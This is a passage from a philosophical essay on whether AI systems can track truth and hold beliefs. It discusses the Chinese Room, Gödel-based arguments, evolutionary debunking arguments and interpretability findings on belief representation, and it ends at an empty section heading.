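In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the distinction inside the network. They gave models short passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. To find out how, the researchers copied small parts of the activations from one passage into another and checked whether the answer changed.

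One component holds the colour but does not determine whether it is Anna's opinion or the fact. Steele and colleagues found the activations that controlled answers about Anna's belief, and these were about 90 percent as effective at changing answers about reality. Another component, active where the question ends, determines which of the two colours the model reports. When the researchers copied this component from a passage about a different object in a different colour, the answer switched between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it to be, but never became the other object's colour. When they removed the belief component from the model OLMo-2, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 95.6 percent to zero.

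The models could also work out beliefs that the passage didn't state. In one type of passage, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 percent of cases.

These results are good evidence that even fairly small models separate what a character believes from what the passage presents as real. A model could make the same distinction in a fairy tale, so it does not depend on what is actually true. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states are beliefs. Davidson's man with the coin also recognises his own error, while these experiments only required the models to recognise Anna's.

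### Achilles and the Tortoise

Answering to reasons involves inferring one thing from another, and an inference is more than one thought causing the next. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of a depressive who is struck by how much suffering there is in the world whenever they think "I am having so much fun." The cheerful thought causes the gloomy one without being a reason for it. In 2014 Boghossian proposed that a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of this.

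Lewis Carroll had published a puzzle in 1895 that makes this condition hard to interpret. A tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to accept another statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise agrees and adds C to his list, but he still wants to know why he should accept Z. Achilles now needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on without end.

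If taking the premises to support the conclusion meant believing C, Boghossian's condition would lead to the same regress, because C would be another premise. Boghossian suggests that the thinker instead follows a rule of inference. But following a rule seems to involve seeing that it applies to the case, which looks like a further inference. He accepts that it may not be possible to analyze rule-following any further. Brandom attributes the puzzle to the assumption that every good inference relies on an unstated "if" sentence. Like Sellars, he thinks that "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" is a good inference as it stands, and that anyone who understands the words can see this.

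Carroll's puzzle shows that every reasoner must at some point simply move from premises to a conclusion. A program that checks proofs can do this. It stores A and B as data, but the rule that takes it to Z is part of how it runs, so it never needs C. Its steps also differ from the depressive's, because it would not reach Z from premises that failed to support it. If "taking" the premises to support the conclusion is an ability of this kind, the program has it. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network learns, so the objection that only the programmers recognised the rule as valid would not apply there. Those who think that taking is something more have to explain what it is without adding another premise, which would restart Carroll's regress.

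### More of the same

Hilary Kornblith, who defends a reliability theory of knowledge, thinks philosophers expect too much of reflection. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that thinking about one's own beliefs is one more way of forming beliefs and can be as unreliable as any other. If a belief were acceptable only after a reflective check, the belief that it had passed the check would need checking too. In the thermostat example, reflection is a second sensor that monitors the first. It may make the device more accurate, but it differs from the first sensor only in what it measures.

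Psychologists also have evidence that people are often wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. The reasons they gave had nothing to do with the process that produced the choice.

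Kornblith's argument is strong against the idea that each thinker must privately approve each belief. It is less effective against Sellars, who requires only that people be *able* to justify what they say and that others be able to challenge them. The shoppers could learn that the stockings were identical and withdraw their explanation. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the error through the public practice of testing claims that Sellars had in mind. Still, it is fair to ask why a group of unreliable processes that check one another should differ in kind from a single unreliable process.

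Kornblith also believes that animals know things, as biologists say when they explain animal behaviour. A theory that requires justification for knowledge excludes animals and babies. Some animals can apply a general rule to a new kind of case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes honeybees that learned to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the room they had entered. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. They seem to have learned to look for a match, although they can't give reasons for their choice.

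Brandom would answer that such animals are sentient, meaning aware of their surroundings, but lack the understanding that comes with concepts. This position is consistent, but it gives up part of the original claim. If bees and babies get things right without reasons, then one kind of truth-tracking doesn't need reasons, and the difference in kind is between that and the tracking done by creatures who can justify themselves.

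### Reason that changes everything else

The philosopher Matthew Boyle offers a way to resist Kornblith's picture of a second sensor. He calls a theory of the human mind additive if it holds that people perceive and desire much as other animals do, and also have a separate ability to reflect on the results. Boyle argues instead for a transformative theory, on which being rational changes what perceiving and desiring are. On this view, when a person sees that the ball is red, what they see is already something they could offer as a reason, rather than the result of an animal perception that reason then inspects.

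Boyle's main objection to additive theories is that they divide the mind in two, much as Descartes divided mind from body. Their defenders must explain how reason can draw on perceptions that are not in a form it can use, and why perception and reason belong to a single thinker. His is the most radical claim of a difference in kind, because it implies that nobody could turn a thermostat into a thinker by adding parts. Adding a device that produces justifications would only give the thermostat a second mechanism that doesn't understand anything. For Boyle, the difference lies in the inner process and affects every part of it.

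Learning to read suggests what such a transformation could be like. A child who can't read sees a street sign as a pattern of shapes, while a fluent reader can hardly help seeing a word. It would be odd to describe the reader's experience as the child's experience plus a separate act of interpretation. But the child becomes a reader by practising, through many small changes in the same brain. A transformation of the whole can therefore happen gradually, even if its result is new in kind.

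The argument also counts less against trained networks than against devices assembled from separate modules. Training adjusts all of a network's layers together, so learning to give reasons may change how a model processes its other inputs. It is unclear whether this ever amounts to the change Boyle describes, partly because he doesn't offer a test for it. A transformative theory also has to explain what human and animal perception have in common, since a person and a dog can both see the same cat run towards a tree.

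### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". His later work connects caring with objectivity. He thought that people can be right or wrong about objects only because they refuse to tolerate what should be impossible, and that this takes a commitment machines don't have. Suppose a chess player seems to see one of her bishops on two squares at once. If she cares whether she is playing chess, she can't just accept it. She has to look again, find out whether someone has added a piece, or abandon the game. Scientists likewise check their instruments when they get a result that their theory forbids, and they may eventually have to give up the theory.

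The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith took up this idea in a 2019 book that distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation that computers do extremely well. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, quote his definition of judgment as "deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". On Smith's account, a system that judges has to distinguish its representations from the world and defer to the world when the two don't match.

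Haugeland and Smith mean that nothing is at stake for a machine when it gets an impossible result. They can't mean that machines never react to such results, since a chess program can easily detect an illegal position and stop the game. But a bored laboratory technician may recheck a strange reading only because the rules require it, and the corrected reading is just as accurate. Caring is very important in practice because it keeps people looking for errors when nobody has told them to. It is less clear that a correction made without caring fails to track the truth.

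Giannakidou and Mari argue that ChatGPT cannot judge anything to be true, because it has neither evidence connected with reality nor private beliefs and preferences. They conclude that it can't even have false beliefs. Their point about evidence depends on how a system is connected to the world, which engineers can change. Their point about preferences is puzzling, since their own account allows that preferences can lead people to ignore the evidence, and a thinker free of such preferences would presumably judge better.

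### Sensitivity to norms and responsibility for claims

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues that language models already take part in the practice that Sellars and Brandom describe. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the town's replica of the tower. People can draw conclusions from what the model says, challenge it and get it to change its answer. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity and thinks a system can have it without a mind.

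He contrasts it with norm-responsibility, which requires speakers to recognise that the norms bind *them* and to treat what they say as their own commitment. He calls this a difference in kind and holds that current models have no norm-responsibility at all. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a model may agree, apologise, and then repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Responsibility for the mistake falls on the people who build, deploy and use the model.

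Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and some can store notes from earlier conversations. Leighton doesn't think either ability makes a model responsible for its reasoning. A model may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, with nothing pushing it to reconcile the two, and its stored notes are just more text that influences the next answer. To be responsible, it would have to recognize its earlier reasoning as its own and let it constrain what it says later. If the two conflicted, it would have to defend, revise or withdraw one of them.

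Leighton makes a good case that asserting something takes more than producing an appropriate sentence. But his example of the repeated mistake proves too much. A person with severe amnesia can make a claim, defend it, withdraw it, and make it again the next morning, yet nobody would say that he had never asserted anything. Legal accountability is not essential either, since a small child can know that it is raining without being legally accountable for what she says about it.

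Leighton's account of the gap also contains a tension. He says that better training cannot close it, because the distinction between a tool and an agent is conceptual. But he also says that his analysis applies only to current designs, and engineers could try to meet the requirements he lists. A system could keep a record of its claims, compare new ones with it and report any conflict. If that were enough, current models would lack only a set of abilities. Leighton would probably answer that such a system still lacks "reflexive self-consciousness", an awareness of itself as the one making the claims. But then the difference would no longer depend on reasons alone, and he would need a further argument that no machine could be conscious of itself in this way.

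## The view that truth requires consciousness or insight that computation lacks

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding. In his view, a system that recorded its claims and reported every conflict among them would still understand nothing. Other philosophers hold that thoughts get their content from conscious experience, or that physical causes alone cannot make a belief reasonable. Some think mathematicians can see truths that no computer could prove.

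### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions about a story, or that the ones going out are answers. His target was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it.

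With good enough rules, Searle's answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
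3. So running the program is not enough.

Searle locates the difference between himself and a computer in the inner process. He knows what his English words mean, while a computer manipulates symbols only by their shapes. He says the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial understanding he has of German.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system may understand what he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". David Cole objects that even then the Chinese answers would not be Searle's. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply would come from the program and its data, not from Searle's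 height or breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone with different memories and beliefs, so Searle's ignorance is no evidence either way. Cole's objection shows that the second step proves less than Searle needs, though it doesn't prove that anyone in the room understands Chinese.

Other critics would put the computer in a robot with cameras. Searle replies that the cameras' signals could reach him as digits on a paper tape, which would only give him more symbols to match. But suppose the digits come from an outdoor thermometer, and the question is whether it is cold outside. The room would answer yes when it was cold and no when it wasn't, so its answers would meet Nozick's conditions for tracking even though Searle had no idea they were about the weather. His argument therefore counts only against the view that tracking amounts to understanding, not against the claim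 that the room tracks the truth.

Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it. This seems the right conclusion to draw from the Chinese Room. Defenders of the function view would agree that a program in isolation doesn't determine what its symbols are about, but this doesn't show that a computer with a suitable history and sensors has no states with content. Searle himself regarded the brain as a machine and allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers would think too.

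### Whether a computer really computes

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumes that computers manipulate symbols. He drops this assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). A physicist can measure the voltages in a chip, but it is a convention that four volts counts as a 1 and seven volts as a 0. Engineers could build the same computer from water pipes or trained pigeons. Searle argues that everything computes on the textbook definition of computation. For example, some molecules in the wall behind him move in a pattern that matches the structure of the word processor WordStar, so by that definition the wall is running WordStar.

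Searle accepts that a stricter definition might exclude the wall but, as Preston points out, he has a second argument that he considers more fundamental. Under any definition, someone has to assign the symbols, because being a symbol is not a physical feature like mass. Nature might produce an object shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Searle concludes that the brain, considered in itself, processes no information. When he sees a car coming, light sets off electrochemical reactions that end in a visual experience. A computer model of vision ends in a sentence about a car, which means something only to a reader. If he is right, a person who sees the car differs from an information processor in the way a hurricane differs from a program that simulates one.

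The wall example is easier to answer. A computer running WordStar responds to a key press as the program specifies, and it would have responded differently to a different key. Nothing anyone does to the wall has corresponding effects. Colombo and Piccinini's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes an answer to the second argument. On mechanistic accounts, a system computes if it has the *function* of turning inputs into outputs by a rule that could apply to any physical medium. It has that function either because computing now contributes to an organism's goals, or because computing helped the organism's ancestors survive or helped the organism learn. Neither fact depends on anyone's interpretation. Colombo and Piccinini admit that philosophers still disagree about whether brains have such a function and stomachs lack it. Searle later argued that functions are also relative to observers,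 because saying that the heart's function is to pump blood presupposes that survival is good. A defender of historical functions can reply that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, whether or not anybody values survival.

Searle's argument about symbols matters less for tracking than for theories that treat the mind as a program. Natural information, such as the information carried by tree rings, doesn't need symbols, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A network connected to a wall sensor might change its reports if someone opened the window. Whether it would is a physical question, even if it takes an observer to call those changes computation.

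### Experience as the source of content

In his later work, Searle connected understanding with consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Horgan thinks this connection is the real lesson of the Chinese Room. The relevant kind of consciousness is what the philosopher Ned Block calls phenomenal consciousness. *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (Masley, 2026) describes it as the first-person experience of what it is like to be you. Block contrasts it with access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. A machine could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

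Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that phenomenal experience gives thoughts their content, a view called phenomenal intentionality. One of their examples is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about visits or about visitors. It sounds the same either way, but hearing it with one meaning feels different from hearing it with the other. They also think that experience can determine what a thought is about when causal connections cannot. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts, so no causal connection distinguishes a thought about rabbits from one about joined-up rabbit parts. Yet a person thinking that rabbits have tails seems to know which of these thoughts they are having. Theories of function faced the same difficulty with the frog that snaps at a pellet, and on this view experience would resolve it.

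Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), argues against identifying what a state represents with what it tracks. A ripe tomato looks as if a simple red quality covers its skin, but physicists find only a tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. The visual state tracks this tendency, so a tracking theory implies that the state represents it correctly. Mendelovici thinks the state represents the simple quality, which no tomato has. Colour vision would then be useful and consistent but always wrong. Her argument depends on people's judgments about what their experience presents to them, which a defender of functional theories may not trust.

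The main evidence on the other side comes from unconscious perception. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between patterns that hid it from awareness, then asked participants whether a second, visible number was larger or smaller than five. Participants answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of five, even if one was a digit and the other a word. Their brains apparently represented the size of a number they had not consciously seen.

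Uriah Kriegel, another defender of phenomenal intentionality, says that unconscious states have content only in a secondary sense, because an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. But such an interpreter could presumably attribute content to a machine's states too. Mendelovici holds the stricter view that unconscious states mostly just track things and have no real content. Her view is consistent, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle by experiment, since both sides expect the same reaction times.

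The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you reply "12", but your conscious experience was of hearing a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines content, as phenomenal intentionality holds, you were thinking about 10 and 14 and got the sum wrong, even though your answers would have varied correctly with the questions people actually asked. Phenomenal intentionality therefore implies that someone could track the truth perfectly while thinking something false. The view may be correct about content, but it does not make consciousness necessary for tracking the truth.

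### Smithies on justification

In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Declan Smithies argues that only conscious beings can have justification for believing anything. His evidence includes blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the visual part of the brain. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when experimenters press them to guess where a light is, they often do much better than chance. Smithies thinks this unconscious information gives them no justification for a belief about the light. Block imagined a super-blindsighter who makes such guesses unprompted and comes to trust them. This person resembles Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, because he is reliable but has nothing that supports the belief from his own point of view. Smithies holds that a belief can be justified only by something the believer could in principle recognise by reflection,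 and he thinks only facts about consciousness meet this condition.

Blindsight is an imperfect test. Ian Phillips argues that the patients have weak conscious vision, which they are reluctant to report as seeing. Even if their vision is unconscious, it is also poor, which may be why their guesses seem unjustified. A fair test would compare conscious and unconscious perception of the same quality.

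Unconscious inference is a more serious problem for Smithies. Suppose two doctors each get a strong impression that a patient is seriously ill. One is unknowingly responding to the patient's colour and breathing, the other to his shabby clothes. Their conscious impressions are alike, so on Smithies's view they should be equally justified. Many people would say only the first doctor's belief is reasonable. Susanna Siegel uses similar cases to argue that how an experience came about can make it more or less rational. Smithies can reply that the second doctor is unlucky rather than unreasonable, as some philosophers say of the demon's victims. Neither verdict is obviously right, so his theory of justification remains contested.

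If Smithies's thesis about the standards for justification is true, AlphaFold 2 has no justification for its predictions, although biologists who know its record may have plenty. But Masley points out that only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, and nobody now denies that forklifts lift. Tracking is like lifting in that whether a device does it doesn't depend on whether the device is conscious, while justification in Smithies's sense requires consciousness, as enjoying a meal does.

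### Lewis, Anscombe and Nagel

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, objected to mechanical explanations of thought on different grounds. In *Miracles* (1947) he contrasted two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. The man may have noticed that people muzzle it and that messengers avoid the house, or a black dog may have bitten him in childhood and left him afraid of all black dogs. If the second explanation is right, his belief is worthless as evidence about the dog. Lewis argued that if nature is all there is, physical causes fully explain every belief, and these causes are no more rational than a childhood bite. He concluded that nobody would then believe anything for a reason, including that nature is all there is.

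The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club in 1948. Lewis had called all physical causes irrational, but Anscombe distinguished irrational causes, such as prejudice or wishful thinking, from merely non-rational ones, such as events in nerve cells. We distrust beliefs that come from prejudice because we have found that prejudice often leads people astray, but we have not found that events in nerve cells generally do. She also pointed out that "Why do you believe that?" can be a request for grounds or for causes. To judge whether an argument is valid, we have to look at the argument, and a complete history of the arguer's brain wouldn't make it any less valid.

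A calculator illustrates Anscombe's point. When someone enters 7 + 5, it shows 12 because current flows through certain circuits, and also because 7 + 5 is 12. Both explanations can be true because the designers arranged the circuits so that the display would match the arithmetic. Someone could trace every current and find no step that lacked a physical explanation.

Lewis rewrote the chapter for a 1960 edition, and Anscombe later praised the new version for its honesty and seriousness. In it, he accepts that beliefs have causes but argues that in reasoning, seeing that one thing follows from another must itself cause the new belief. This is a better argument, because one thought can cause another without any inference, as when the depressive's cheerful thoughts cause gloomy ones. But it doesn't show that seeing what follows can't be a physical process. The calculator's circuits follow the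 arithmetic because its designers made them do so, and a naturalist has to explain what made brains follow logic. The usual answer is natural selection, which proponents of the evolutionary argument against naturalism dispute.

Thomas Nagel, an atheist, defends a related view in *The Last Word* (1997) and *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). People can trust their eyesight because they accept that it is a reliable mechanism. Nagel thinks they can't trust basic logic for the same reason, because they would have to use logic to judge whether the mechanism was reliable. On his view, someone who sees that two of their beliefs contradict each other has to regard this as grasping a truth directly. He is right that nobody can check reasoning without using it. But this only concerns the order in which people can justify things, and doesn't settle what happens in the brain when someone grasps a contradiction.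 Anscombe's reply to the claim that causes exclude reasons still seems decisive.

### Gödel's theorem

The last argument claims to prove that human insight is not computation. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Take any such system F that includes basic arithmetic. By coding statements about proofs as statements about numbers, Gödel constructed a sentence G for which F proves

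G ↔ F does not prove G

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a calculation, and F includes the arithmetic needed for it, so F would also prove that it proves G. By the equivalence, F would then prove that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when F does not prove it, G is true.

This reasoning can take place inside F. If Con(F) is the arithmetical statement that F is consistent, then F proves

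Con(F) → G

If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose that I can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that some system F proves.
2. I can see that F is consistent.
3. I can therefore see that G is true.
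4. F cannot prove G, so I can prove something that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He thinks human understanding depends on a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. Lucas and Penrose therefore hold that truth-tracking differs in kind from information processing because the inner process is different.

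The weak point is the second step, as Hilary Putnam explained in 1960, before Lucas published. Without assuming that F is consistent, I can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To prove something F can't, I would have to prove that F is consistent, and I probably couldn't if F is complicated enough to match everything I can do in mathematics.

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem allows a person to be a machine, provided that the person can't both identify their own program and prove it consistent. The program's description might be far too long for them to recognise as theirs, let alone prove consistent. Solomon Feferman, a logician who in 1995 corrected several technical errors in Penrose's account, doubted that any formal system captures how mathematicians think, because they work by trial and error, analogy and hunches,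 and a formal system describes at most their finished proofs.

History gives more reason to doubt the second step. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years reducing arithmetic to a few axioms that he took to be truths of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Frege couldn't see that his own short list of axioms was inconsistent, so it is hard to believe that anyone can see whether a system that captures a whole human mind is consistent.

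Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes that people correct when they notice them, not part of how they are meant to think. That is true, but intending to be consistent is different from being able to prove it. Penrose's second argument assumes that I know my mathematical reasoning is sound, and derives a contradiction from the further assumption that I am the formal system F. David Chalmers replied that the first assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine. Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it could never solve. He believed the first, but he didn't claim that his theorem proved it.

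### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Penrose also argued from how computers performed in practice. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a chess position in which White can draw by leaving a wall of pawns intact. A chess computer, Deep Thought, took a rook instead, which broke up the wall and lost the game. Computers did have some early successes in mathematics, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions a 1957 program that proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and the 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. A sceptic could say that the first was an exercise in logic and that the computer only checked cases in the second.

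On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among the results in theoretical computer science. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 problems in the papers, it solved 63 percent completely and another 27 percent in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching, and most of the others are general proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT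 Pro.

About 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. One contained a sign error that invalidated both its own argument and a construction the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

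Lean checks whether a conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the conclusion is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the code as a statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that proves something other than the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Searle could fairly cite this as a case of symbols that need a reader to give them meaning. But mathematicians also have to compare their own formulas with what they meant, and needing to do so doesn't make the proofs any less correct.

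These results undercut the claim that finding deep mathematical truths requires an insight that machines lack. The model found such truths, so either it has that insight or the insight isn't necessary. Penrose's chess position made it plausible that computers fail where understanding is needed, and mathematics was his best example of understanding.

Lucas's argument, by contrast, implies only that for each consistent machine there is at least one truth that a person can prove and the machine cannot. A model could prove every open conjecture in the textbooks without proving its own Gödel sentence, so no list of successes could refute Lucas. The mathematical record doesn't support him either. Mathematicians generally expect that they could write out any accepted proof in a formal system, given enough time, and Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody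 has identified an accepted theorem that people could prove only by doing something no machine could do. The sign error also makes the model look more like Frege than like F, since Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems and nobody knows that everything the model asserts is consistent.

This evidence doesn't refute Searle's argument either, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers would be perfect. With enough time and paper, he could do the model's calculations by hand and produce a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without knowing that it was about mathematics. Those who think that truth requires consciousness can say the same about every machine-made proof. But they can no longer say that a machine without consciousness would fail to find the proofs, so they have to explain what consciousness adds to getting a theorem right.

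## Does training for something other than truth produce truth-tracking?

Natural selection is the usual explanation of why brains follow logic, but it favours beliefs for helping an animal survive and reproduce, not for being true. Language models are in a similar position, because pretraining rewards matching existing text and human raters reward answers they like. Whether such processes can still produce states that vary with the facts is a question about a system's relation to the world and, on the function view, also about what the states mean.

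### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that evolution alone gives us no reason to expect true beliefs. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he points out that selection acts on behaviour, and that many combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same behaviour. His example is a prehistoric man called Paul, who runs away from tigers. Paul may run because he wants to live and believes that tigers are dangerous. But he would survive just as well if he wanted a tiger to eat him, believed that each one he met probably wouldn't, and ran off to look for a better one.

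Plantinga later argued that if a belief's content makes no difference to survival, the belief is as likely to be false as true. For someone with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters are true would then be less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. He concludes that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, has reason to distrust all of their beliefs, including those two.

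The calculation requires the beliefs to be independent, and they aren't. Paul's odd belief saves him only when combined with his odd desire, and only from tigers. If he still wants to be eaten, he will need another false belief to keep him safe when he meets a wolf, and another when he chooses where to sleep. People form beliefs by general methods, such as looking and learning from experience, and a method that often went wrong would rarely produce errors that cancelled out. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, quote W. V. Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

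Defenders of the function view also reject the assumption that content makes no difference. If tigers set off a state in Paul's brain, and his ancestors passed it on because it made them run from danger, then on their view the state means danger. Plantinga answers that indicating a predator differs from believing something about it, since a state in a frog can indicate flies without the frog believing anything. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the contents of beliefs are unconnected with what brain states indicate. His argument is most worrying for beliefs that never affected anyone's survival, such as beliefs about metaphysics, because selection could not have corrected the methods that produce them.

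### "Fitness beats truth"

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a related argument about perception. He compares what we see to icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps someone open a file, but the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. In 2021 Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues published a theorem in support of this view. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes the theorem as a contest between a "truth-first" animal and a "fitness-first" one. Both receive the same signals from several territories and must choose a territory. The truth-first animal works out the most probable state of each territory and chooses the one whose state would be worth most. The fitness-first animal averages each territory's payoff over all the states that could have produced the signal, and chooses the territory with the highest average.

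For example, an animal might have to choose between two pools. The blue pool has a 60 percent chance of being fresh water, worth 5 units of fitness, and a 40 percent chance of being poisonous, worth nothing. The green pool is certainly muddy water, worth 4. The truth-first animal takes the blue pool to be fresh because that is more likely, chooses it, and gains 3 units on average. The fitness-first animal chooses the green pool and gains 4. The theorem generalises this to animals with n possible perceptions. If every possible set of payoffs and starting probabilities counts equally, the fitness-first strategy drives out the truth-first one with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is 0.8 for 11 perceptions and 0.98 for 101.

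The truth-first animal loses because it ignores the 40 percent chance of poison. An animal that cared only about accuracy would keep track of that chance and could use it to choose the green pool. The fitness-first animal also needs the right probabilities, so the theorem shows only that it is a mistake to act on the most likely possibility alone. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* distinguishes tasks in which fitness requires truth from those in which a shortcut is enough. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) adds that the theorem doesn't explain how an animal could find the features that matter for its fitness.

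Hoffman's argument is stronger when an animal can perceive only a few categories. Suppose pools have four equally common levels of salt, and an animal can see these levels as only two colours.

| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the animal needs a little salt | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Payoff if the animal needs a lot of salt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Colours that follow the salt level | red | red | green | green |
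| Colours that follow the first payoff | red | green | green | red |

When the animal needs a moderate amount of salt, colours that follow the salt level are useless, because red and green pools are both worth 3 on average. Colours that follow the payoff are ideal, because every green pool is worth 6 and every red one nothing. Selection will therefore favour colours that make the saltiest and the least salty pools look alike. Yet both sets of colours carry one bit of information about the salt level, and an animal that sees the payoff colours tracks perfectly whether a pool is moderately salty. In this example, selection determines which facts the animal tracks, but doesn't make it track falsehoods. Hoffman could reply that green looks like a simple property of the water, as red looks like a simple property of a tomato, but that objection concerns content rather than tracking.

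*n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) notes that the theorem also assumes that both the perceptual system and the payoffs stay fixed. Berke and colleagues (2022) challenge this assumption in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Someone may want a stick as firewood on one occasion and as a weapon on another, but the stick looks the same both times. In the salt example, an animal that needs a little salt on some days and a lot on others can't rely on either set of two colours. Four colours, one for each level, would serve both needs. In Berke and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, the more independent goals a fixed perceptual system had to serve, the more accurately the fittest systems represented the world. Manolo Martínez similarly argues that Hoffman's reasoning works only for creatures that respond to single cues. A creature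 that has to combine several pieces of information to find out what is useful does best by first working out how things are.

Some errors survive selection. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) models agents that play games with their neighbours and can inherit a mistaken view of the payoffs. When competition is mild, mistakes that encourage cooperation can persist because they benefit the group as a whole, even though an agent that began to see the payoffs correctly could gain in the short term by exploiting its neighbours. Selection for something other than truth therefore tends to produce truth-tracking when the same information has to serve many purposes, but not when a particular error is itself useful.

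### What text prediction rewards

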